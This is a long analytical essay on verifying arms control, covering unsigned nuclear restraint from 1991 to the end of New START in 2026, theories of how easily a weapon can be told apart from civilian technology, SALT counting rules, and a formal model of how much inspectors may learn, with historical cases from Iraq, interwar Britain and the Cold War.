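The initiatives also required unusually little sacrifice from the United States. With Germany reunited and Soviet forces leaving eastern Europe, American nuclear artillery had lost most of its purpose. The exchange is therefore good evidence that, without a signed agreement, a state may give up weapons it no longer values much, but weaker evidence that it would give up something it badly wanted.

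### What a signature adds

Speed is the clearest advantage of doing without a treaty. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged their promises in eight days in the autumn of 1991, whereas the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. A US president also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty, but can announce restraint without them. A slower process might have produced nothing, because the Soviet Union was only months from breaking up.

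Restraint that one leader can announce alone is easy for that leader or the next one to cancel. Countries can also leave treaties, as the United States legally left the ABM Treaty, but it had to give six months' notice. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice when it ended its unsigned restraint in 1961. The ABM Treaty also set up a standing commission where the two sides could privately raise doubts about compliance. In 2004, without a signed agreement, the Americans had no such commission and no agreed definitions or data to appeal to.

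States might be able to agree on restraints quickly through political promises and add safeguards later. Acton and colleagues argue that such promises can prepare the way for legally binding agreements, and the history of nuclear testing gives this some support. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and in August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

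The initiatives of 1991, by contrast, did not lead to a binding treaty. Sokov recalls that Gorbachev also proposed talks on one for short-range weapons, with verification. The United States did not accept, and within a few years Russia no longer wanted such a treaty. Once Washington had most of what it wanted, it had less reason to bargain for the rest. In 2019, Sokov nevertheless recommended the informal approach for missiles in Europe because he thought formal talks would probably fail and make relations worse.

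### After New START

The New START treaty of 2010 was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) gives its main limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The treaty also allowed 18 inspections a year.

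Unsigned restraint began to replace the treaty three years before it expired. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, including inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States said it would do the same, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026).

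On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Neither side had to work out where to stop, because both already knew the limits and had applied them for years. But the offer did not restore the inspections that the two sides needed to confirm each other's warhead numbers. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) argued that the offer deserved suspicion because Russia itself had ended the checks.

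President Donald Trump at first called the offer a "good idea". By January he was more casual. Arms Control Today's *Trump on New START* (2026) quotes him saying, "If it expires, it expires. We'll just do a better agreement." The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. DW (2026) reported that Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" that day and asked for a new, modernised one instead of an extension.

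The United States objected mainly to what the limits left out. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that in a speech the next day, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, criticised New START for ignoring Russia's much larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons. The promises of 1991 and 1992 had left these weapons uncounted, and they had now become a reason to refuse another unsigned promise. DiNanno also wanted a future agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal, but China declined to join any talks.

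There was also a case for accepting the freeze. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States began to expand its own force. If she was right, the freeze would have protected the United States at least as much as Russia.

Russia's position shifted within a week. On the day the treaty expired, its foreign ministry said that neither side was bound any longer, even by its earlier declarations. On 11 February the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, PBS reported.

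Accounts differ on whether the two governments made a deal. The news site Axios reported that their representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. Liang notes that the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In August, Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) nevertheless stated as fact that the two countries had agreed to six months. It also describes Russia as still keeping to the limits and cites a foreign ministry source who said there was no dialogue with Washington on the subject.

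The United States may be keeping to the limits as well. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), also from August, reports that Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, knew of no sign that the United States had exceeded them. That does not prove an implicit trade, because Washington could be matching Russian restraint or could simply not have decided yet whether to put more warheads on its missiles. DiNanno had pointed out that it had the spare capacity to do so. Outside observers could tell which explanation was right only if Russia exceeded the limits or Washington ordered its forces to expand.

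Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits or timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Trump did not rule out mutual inspections of nuclear arsenals. On 20 November Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said he saw no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

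*From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that all three countries could voluntarily keep to the old treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might find this acceptable because, as the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes, it would probably stay under 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. The promise would therefore constrain China only if it kept building.

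The year of restraint that Putin offered ends in February 2027. Lavrov's promise to parliament had no end date and depended only on what the United States did, so Russia's statements leave unclear how long the restraint is supposed to last.

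## Why some weapons are easier to identify than others

British officials could count Japan's battleships in the 1920s, but American intelligence agencies today can give only a rough estimate of Russia's short-range nuclear warheads. Warheads are smaller and easier to hide. A weapon is also hard to identify if it looks like something its owner has a good peaceful reason to have.

Almost every weapon is related to a civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual-use doesn't help much in judging whether rivals can limit it. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two measures instead. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it affects how closely rivals have to watch each other. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology, and it affects how much the state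 could lose by letting a rival watch closely.

### How an observer tells the difference

Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology is by four attributes, starting with its physical properties. Some biological agents are hard to identify because they are microscopic and have both peaceful and lethal uses.

A weapon is harder to identify when developing it takes the same equipment and methods as a civilian programme, because a state can hide the work inside that programme. In 1957 the CIA concluded that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a nuclear weapons programme.

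The deployment pattern is where a state puts the technology and how the state operates it. In the 1970s, for example, the superpowers launched their space rockets from open pads at well-known sites but kept their long-range missiles in silos in remote areas.

Speed of conversion is how quickly the owner could turn the civilian version into a weapon. If conversion takes a long time, rivals are more likely to notice before the weapon is ready.

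An analyst considers all four attributes before grading the technology as high or low. The code book in Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix sets no fixed weights, so the grade is a judgement. For example, Vaynman and Volpe grade air defence as highly distinguishable because a working system combines guided missiles, launchers and very precise radars in a way that no civilian installation does. They give it this grade even though NASA once built research rockets from the leftover motors of Nike Ajax anti-aircraft missiles, which might suggest that the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart.

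### How much an alarm is worth

When civilian and military activities look alike, a state that watches its rival gets many false alarms. Suppose A is watching 1,000 suspect sites in B, and 5 per cent of them (50 sites) are real violations. A's sensor has a 90 per cent hit rate, so it raises an alarm at 45 of the 50. It also has a 10 per cent false alarm rate, so it raises an alarm at 95 of the 950 innocent sites. The chance that any one alarm is right is

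45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32 per cent.

About two thirds of A's accusations would be wrong, even though the sensor gives the right answer at 90 per cent of the sites.

Making the sensor more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught all 50 violations, only 34 per cent of alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent helps far more, and this is easier when innocent sites look different from violations. In the table, the hit rate stays at 90 per cent.

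| Share of sites that are violations | Alarm is right, 10% false alarm rate | Alarm is right, 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

A could also add a second sensor of the same quality and act only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, a joint alarm would be right 81 per cent of the time, though A would miss 19 per cent of violations instead of 10. But with dual-use technology, the errors often aren't independent. A repair craft that can approach other satellites may look threatening on both radar and telescope. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's errors, a joint alarm is still right only 32 per cent of the time.

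More innocent sites also mean more false alarms. If the same 50 violations were spread among 10,000 sites, A would get 995 false alarms, and only about 4 per cent of all alarms would be correct. Vaynman and Volpe treat integration mainly as a reason to fear inspectors, but this example suggests that it also makes violations harder to find.

Allied inspectors faced a similar problem in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machines from those meant for weapons, such as lathes for making guns. This was difficult, and according to a history that Vaynman and Volpe cite, the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the cover of railway work. Because the Allies left much of the machinery in place, the inspectors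 had to keep returning for surprise visits.

### What an inspector might learn

A defeated Germany had to let inspectors in, but states that are free to refuse will consider what else inspectors might see. That depends on how integrated the technology is.

Vaynman and Volpe take their two attributes of integration from economists' work on general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. Pervasiveness is the range and depth of a technology's uses. Marginal cost is the cost of producing and using one more unit, and it matters because cheap technologies spread. Commercial competition made small drones cheap, and armies and businesses now use them for many jobs. By contrast, each American Titan II missile cost about $20.7 million in 2022 dollars, and its hardened site cost another $78 million. Long-range rockets had only a few uses, such as carrying warheads and launching satellites.

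Analysts grade military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it only for niche jobs such as setting off avalanches safely. Only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, but much of the economy depends on the chemical industry.

Suppose two states agree to ban armed drones and allow inspectors into civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn about weak points in the unarmed drones the host's army uses, or how many drones the country could build in a war. They might also copy the design of a commercial power system. An inspector at a nuclear power station would learn much less about the host's other forces.

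West German officials weighed these risks in 1967, during negotiations on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of West Germany's defences. They also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that their country was not secretly building a bomb, giving the Soviet Union less reason to attack.

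### Four combinations and 29 cases

Combining the two measures gives four types of technology, each with its own prediction. Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 weapons technologies. They split five of the technologies into two periods because the technology had changed, which made 29 cases. The last column of the table counts the cases in which they list a negotiated agreement, excluding limits that the victors of a war imposed on the losers.

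| Type of technology | Prediction | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | Best prospects, with few obstacles to checking | 2 | 2 |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | Modest prospects, with close inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Distinguishable, many uses | Modest prospects, with checks from a distance or restricted inspections | 16 | 13 |
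| Indistinguishable, many uses | Worst prospects, a "dead zone" for agreements | 5 | 1 |

Long-range rockets since 1970 and space technology before 1970 are the two cases with the best prospects for arms control. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe consider flawed because it has serious verification problems.

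States reached agreements on some indistinguishable technologies with few uses, including nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. They reached these agreements partly by limiting only what they could check. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield, where it was easiest to see. The NPT of 1968 let countries without nuclear weapons produce nuclear material as long as international inspectors could verify that the purpose was peaceful. A senior American official explained in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear plant but usually couldn't tell what went on inside without an inspection.

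Most conventional weapons are distinguishable and have many uses. States checked some limits on them, such as those in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, without inspectors. For small or mobile weapons, they allowed restricted inspections. Under the Korean Armistice of 1953, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go.

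States reached agreements in 15 of the 18 cases involving distinguishable technologies but only four of the 11 involving indistinguishable ones. Integration makes almost no difference on its own, as states reached agreements in five of eight cases where the technology had few uses and 14 of 21 where it had many. It seems to affect how states check an agreement more than whether they reach one. It may also matter more for indistinguishable technologies, where states reached agreements in three of six cases with few uses and one of five with many, but there are too few cases to show much.

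### Missiles that looked like space rockets

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed to an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels.

Both countries launched satellites and astronauts on rockets they had developed as missiles. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first satellite, into orbit on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States launched its early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. In December 1962 an American intelligence estimate reported that analysts had found the main facilities of the Soviet space programme. But the space and missile programmes shared rockets and launch sites, so finding the facilities did not reveal which rockets were for war.

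The United States did not want to limit space exploration, so it needed another way to stop either side from stockpiling space rockets and converting them into missiles. The appendix by Vaynman and Volpe describes the checks that American officials proposed. Each side would declare its missile and space rocket factories, how many space rockets it planned to build, and what each was for. It would also give notice of every launch and let observers examine the rocket beforehand.

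The Soviet Union rejected inspections. American officials also had private doubts, because inspectors who checked re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might learn secrets about American warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. The officials decided that inspections of factories that made these vehicles were not in the American interest, even while their negotiators defended the proposal in public.

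By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles were easier to tell apart. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads, and crews still spent days preparing them on open pads. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so both countries had moved them into hardened silos. American analysts could now distinguish the two programmes, according to a 1971 intelligence estimate. In the SALT talks, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit launchers.

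Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change in the rockets made agreement possible. An earlier article by Coe and Vaynman emphasised better satellites. Both explanations are probably right, because moving missiles into silos helps a rival only if it can see the silos. But the intelligence estimates support the newer argument. Analysts had found the main launch sites by 1962, and in 1971 they attributed their greater confidence to differences in the rockets.

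Neither explanation fully accounts for the balance of forces. The Soviet Union was behind in 1964 and expected to catch up, so it would have had reason to refuse a freeze even if missiles had looked nothing like space rockets. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

The negotiators had also changed what they were limiting. The 1960s proposals required checks on factories, but a rival could check the 1972 launcher limits without knowing what every rocket factory was making.

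Missiles and space rockets may become harder to tell apart again. In 2020 Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher, the kind of platform many countries use to deploy missiles. Its space and missile programmes have also both tested solid-fuel rockets. Outsiders can still tell the launches apart, but other states worry that Iran could use its space programme to develop long-range missiles.

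### Spacecraft that could repair or destroy

Satellites became harder to identify over the same years. In the 1960s most had a single purpose, and an observer could often work out that purpose from a satellite's orbit and radio signals. Early spy satellites, for example, usually flew over the poles so that they would pass over the whole Earth as it turned.

American officials were therefore willing to sign the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, without any provision for inspections. The promise was also easy to make because missiles could deliver nuclear warheads more cheaply and effectively than satellites.

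Spacecraft became much more capable in the 1970s. They could now change orbit, meet another craft and dock with it. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Soviet analysts feared that the American Space Shuttle might attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The CIA later warned that the Soviet Union could use the Mir space station as cover for military research.

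In 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration tried to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, in the ban. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian craft, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to confirm this. The Americans also suspected that some Soviet satellites contained hidden weapons.

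These talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 damaged relations. In June of that year, the same two governments had signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. This contrast is some of the best evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because political relations were the same for both technologies.

Soviet proposals to ban anti-satellite weapons in the early 1980s failed too. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. The administration considered the alternative, letting Soviet inspectors examine American spacecraft, an unacceptable risk to secret information. Another round of talks, from 1987 to 1989, ended without a ban, although in the same period the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which included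 extensive missile inspections.

The difficulty of verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons was probably real. Carter's officials concluded in 1977 that a ban would be extremely hard to verify, even though their government wanted one. The Soviet Union had been testing such weapons since the 1970s, and the United States successfully tested one in 1985. The Reagan administration wanted an American anti-satellite weapon, which may have led it to exaggerate the difficulty and made officials less willing to look for a solution.

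The superpowers did limit some uses of anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe note that analysts often interpret the SALT promise not to interfere with each other's sensors as a ban on attacking reconnaissance satellites, although it did not stop either side from owning weapons that could attack them. An attack is easier to identify than a hidden capability, but the satellite may already be lost by the time the attack is identified. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting behaviour in this way for technologies in the dead zone, where they also place AI.

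### How far to trust the results

The grades come from Vaynman and Volpe's own project. Under its code book, analysts assess a technology and then record what happened in negotiations, so they may know the outcome when they choose a grade. The dividing line between periods is also a judgement. For both rockets and space technology it is 1970, which separates a failed negotiation from a later success for rockets, and a successful negotiation from a later failure for space. The history supports a change around that time, but the appendix also dates the start of the American move to silos to the mid-1960s.

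Two of the theory's predictions are hard to prove wrong because they give a technology "modest" prospects, which fits both an agreement and a failure. Vaynman and Volpe rate the failed missile freeze as strong support for the theory, and they count the success of the NPT as support too. For these two groups, the theory predicts more clearly what kind of checking states will accept than whether they will agree. It makes firm predictions about success only for the groups with the best and worst prospects, which contain seven cases in total.

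Other causes are also hard to rule out. States may fail to limit a weapon because they want it, or because they don't care enough to negotiate. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge this problem for early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, and count both as neutral evidence. They do the same for airships, railway guns and torpedoes, which victors restricted after a war. The problem may also affect motor vehicles, since few governments would gain much from limiting trucks.

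The test covered only weapons and the vehicles or systems that carry them, leaving out components and production equipment. This made the test harder for the theory to pass. Semiconductors, high-performance computers and internal combustion engines would all have counted as indistinguishable and widely used, and no agreement limits them. Adding them would have made the dead zone look more convincing, but states had little reason to limit most of them anyway.

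There is good evidence that poor distinguishability makes agreement harder, but it does not show how much harder. A stronger test would have people grade the technologies from descriptions that leave out the agreements and failed talks.

### Creating a visible difference

Negotiators can write rules that make a weapon easier to identify, including rules that make it easier to tell one weapon from another. Vaynman and Volpe's measure of distinguishability does not cover differences between weapons, because it compares military uses only with civilian ones.

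SALT II negotiators wanted to limit missiles with MIRVs, which are independently aimed warheads, but satellites could not see these warheads inside a silo. An American draft from November 1975 still listed MIRV verification as unresolved (*SALT Two Joint Draft Text*, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975).

The solution was a counting rule based on flight tests. To test a missile with MIRVs, a state has to fly it a long way and release dummy warheads, which a rival can track with radars and ships. The final text, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines MIRV launchers as those of the types "developed and tested" for launching such missiles. An agreed statement, reproduced by Law Insider, adds that if one launcher meets this definition, all launchers of the same type do too. Only test and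 training launchers were exempt from the count.

Suppose B has 300 launchers of one type and has tested that type with MIRVs. Of these, 200 hold missiles with several warheads and 100 hold missiles with one. All 300 count toward the ceiling, so B uses 100 places on single-warhead missiles, but A can check the total without looking inside any silo.

Under the rule, A no longer has to distinguish single-warhead missiles from MIRV missiles in these launchers, which its sensors could not do, because both now count as MIRV missiles. The rule also gives each side a reason to think carefully before the first MIRV test, since that test can change the status of every launcher of the type. A state could evade the rule by deploying MIRVs without testing them, but it could not be confident that they would work.

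SALT II used the same reasoning to decide what counted as an ICBM launcher. If either side had developed and tested one launcher for ICBMs, all launchers of that type counted, according to the text from the Federation of American Scientists. START I later extended the idea to warheads. Under the US Department of State's *START Treaty*, each missile of a new type counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had flight-tested on that type. The treaty also required the launch canisters for different types of ICBM to look different, so each side had to build equipment that the other could recognise.

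SALT II set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, but a bomber with cruise missiles could look much like one without them. The negotiators therefore called for "functionally related observable differences", which are features that an outsider can see and that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job.

The United States put a curved fairing where the wing meets the body on B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could recognise them. The fairing was not needed to launch missiles, so it identified only the aircraft that the Americans chose to mark. A feature that an aircraft needs for its task is better evidence, because a state cannot cheat by leaving it off and still have the aircraft do that task.

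The United States never ratified SALT II, but it and the Soviet Union each said they would keep to its limits as long as the other did. The United States gave up this commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. That November it passed the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 by putting its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service.

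## How much checking a bargain needs and what the checking gives away

Satellites let the superpowers count each other's silos and recognise marked bombers. When a weapon is too small or too mobile to track by satellite, a state has to send inspectors, who will also see things that the agreement doesn't cover. In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's armed forces. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

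Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is so rare. If states feared only cheating, they could open their territory to each other's inspectors. In their formal model, a deal lasts only if the inspecting state learns enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack or start an arms race.

### How the model works

States A and B bargain over an issue that divides them. B can try to build a new weapon, which would help it get better terms, and A wants to prevent this. Each round has up to four steps:

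1. A offers B a settlement for the round, or ends the game with a costly action such as invading B or building up its own forces.
2. If A has made an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring.
3. B accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict and ends the game.
4. If B has accepted, it secretly decides whether to invest in the weapon.

If the investment succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A may still receive evidence in the next round that B tried, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring. B can see everything A does. In the model, A never gets a false alarm, which favors A because real sensors often produce them. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain without changing the main results.

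Without a deal, B invests when it can and stays closed to monitoring. It stays closed because inspections would help A in a conflict, not to hide the investment, which A expects anyway. A real government may therefore have a reason to refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons.

### When a state can do without inspectors

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms in return. If A catches B cheating, they go back to arming or fighting. When A has only its own spies and sensors, a deal is possible if

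δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[WnB − VpB].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | How much a state cares about the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1 |
| λ | The chance that one round of investment produces the weapon |
| τc | The chance that A detects a failed investment while B is closed to monitoring |
| S | The surplus, meaning the total value of lasting peace minus what the two states would get if the deal collapsed |
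| k | The cost to B of one round of investment |
| WnB | What conflict is worth to B once it has the weapon |
| VpB | What B gets if A catches it and punishes it |

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, the expected gain from investing minus the cost. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer B up to the whole surplus as a reward for complying, but would rather drop the deal than offer more. B loses the reward if the weapon works, because A then knows about it, or if the investment fails and A detects the attempt.

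With invented values of δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1 and a gain from arming (WnB − VpB) of 4, B's temptation is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.28. If the surplus is 1, A has to detect at least about 22 per cent of failed investments. If the surplus is 0.5, A has to detect at least about 54 per cent, because B has less to lose.

The required detection rate also depends on how quickly B can build the weapon. The table keeps the other values the same.

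| Chance that B succeeds in one round | Detection needed, surplus 1 | Detection needed, surplus 0.5 | Detection needed, surplus 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| 10% | 22% | 54% | No rate is enough |
| 20% | 62% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

In three of the cells, even certain detection would not deter B, because B is too likely to finish the weapon before A can react. Coe and Vaynman set this problem aside by assuming that rounds are so short that B rarely finishes the weapon within one. On that assumption, they show that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value. Their result is less reassuring if a state could finish the weapon before its rival could respond.

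In most real rivalries, both states can arm. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their online appendix and find that the surplus must then outweigh both states' temptations. If A and B are identical and share a surplus of 1, each must detect 54 per cent of the other's failed investments, instead of 22 per cent.

The model also supports Schelling's worry about hidden weapons after deep cuts. Coe and Vaynman expect a complete nuclear ban to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons.

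### When inspectors reveal too much

If A's own sensors aren't good enough, B can let inspectors in and raise the detection rate from τc to τo. The deal then has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is the condition above with τo in place of τc. The punishment values also change, because A may now choose to attack while it has the inspectors' information. The security requirement is

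1 + δWoA − k + δ[λWnB + (1 − λ)VcB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

WoA is what conflict is worth to A while B is open, and VcB is what B gets if the deal ends while B is closed. The right side is the total value of permanent peace, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side counts the current round as 1 and adds what each state could get by leaving the deal. A could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and B could expel the inspectors and then arm. If these options combined are worth more than peace, no settlement can satisfy both states.

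An example with the surplus still at 0.5 shows how the requirements interact. Suppose that while B is closed, conflict is worth 11.5 to A and 8 to B, and that it would be worth 12 to B if B had the weapon. Under the security requirement, inspections may then raise A's conflict value to about 11.7 at most. Suppose also that A can detect 20 per cent of failed investments by itself, and that B loses whatever inspections add to A's conflict value.

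If each extra ten percentage points of detection is worth 0.03 to A in a conflict, any detection rate from about 57 to 88 per cent satisfies both requirements. If it is worth 0.1, A needs a rate of at least about 64 per cent, but B cannot safely allow more than about 40 per cent. No level of inspection would then make a deal possible, even though both states would prefer a deal to arming or fighting.

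Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what other secrets are nearby. They compare a ban on making the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. States make the material slowly, in a few large plants, but they could turn it into weapons quickly, at many military bases, and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would have to visit many more sensitive places to check the second ban. The danger of exposing secrets therefore depends on where a state keeps them as well as on how widely it uses the technology.

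The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran followed this pattern. It provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a stricter deal because visits to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

In principle, a neutral inspector could solve the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and to keep everything else secret.

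### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It created an inspection body, UNSCOM, which worked alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to declare its weapons programmes fully, and the Security Council linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament.

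Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of his Special Security Office. Inspectors wanted to investigate the office because it was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam.

Saddam had good reason to worry about the inspectors, because the United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. According to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman draw on, the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured audiotapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime.

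The United States needed inspections. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders learned of important secrets that were still hidden only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Senior American officials therefore took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it still had something to hide. When intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was pursuing banned weapons, they had little direct evidence and relied mainly on presumption.

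The tapes make this the strongest of Coe and Vaynman's cases, because they record what Saddam feared and not just what he told inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* still credits the inspectors with removing most of Iraq's banned capabilities, even without full cooperation. The inspectors were less successful at convincing Washington that nothing was left.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that the United States could have avoided the 2003 war if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. This is harder to accept, because Iraqi leaders had come to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. If they were right, or if American leaders cared more about removing Saddam than about disarming him, Iraq would not have been rewarded for complying, even if inspections had been safer.

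### Britain's empty cupboard

Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which they could count without inspectors, but never agreed to limit armies or air forces. France could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers, and airliner factories could switch to making bombers. French officials wanted inspections to be sure that Germany was still weaker than France. Allied inspectors had difficulty with dual-use factories in Germany after 1919, but British and French officials thought the system had worked.

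Britain did not want inspectors on its own territory. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only if other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked, and British ministers feared that inspections would show the French that this promise was worthless.

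Coe and Vaynman count this as a severe trade-off, and the documents support them. However, Britain feared what an ally would learn, while the danger in their model is that a rival will exploit the information. The American case is closer to the model, because officials in Washington worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

The powers might have avoided inspections by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, since nobody would have had to tell a lorry from an army transport. Coe and Vaynman mention this option in a footnote and point out its obvious cost to the civilian economy. They found little evidence in the records that governments had simply tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Each government tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

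### What the superpowers were willing to show

During most of the Cold War, Washington asked for inspections and Moscow refused them. SIPRI's *Verification*, by Allan Krass, argues that on-site inspection was less useful than many people in the West believed. The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of inspection. Americans thought a promise to disarm meant little without a way to check it, while Soviet officials, according to SIPRI, saw checking without disarmament as close to espionage.

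In 1955 Soviet officials rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal, which would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. In 1959 they accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, since visitors to Antarctica could learn little about Soviet forces. The contrast suggests that their willingness to accept inspections depended on what inspectors would see.

American officials sometimes insincerely proposed inspections that they would not have wanted on American soil, confident that Moscow would say no. In 1984, for example, the Defense Department supported offering unimpeded access to all military and government facilities as part of a chemical weapons treaty. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed the offer because the United States could not accept such access itself.

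Something similar happened in the INF talks. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at sites that might be connected with the banned missiles. As a treaty became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right. They nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it might let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA even suggested no on-site inspections at all. The final treaty restricted where and when inspectors could go.

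Soviet leaders changed their minds too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would show foreigners how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide weaknesses.

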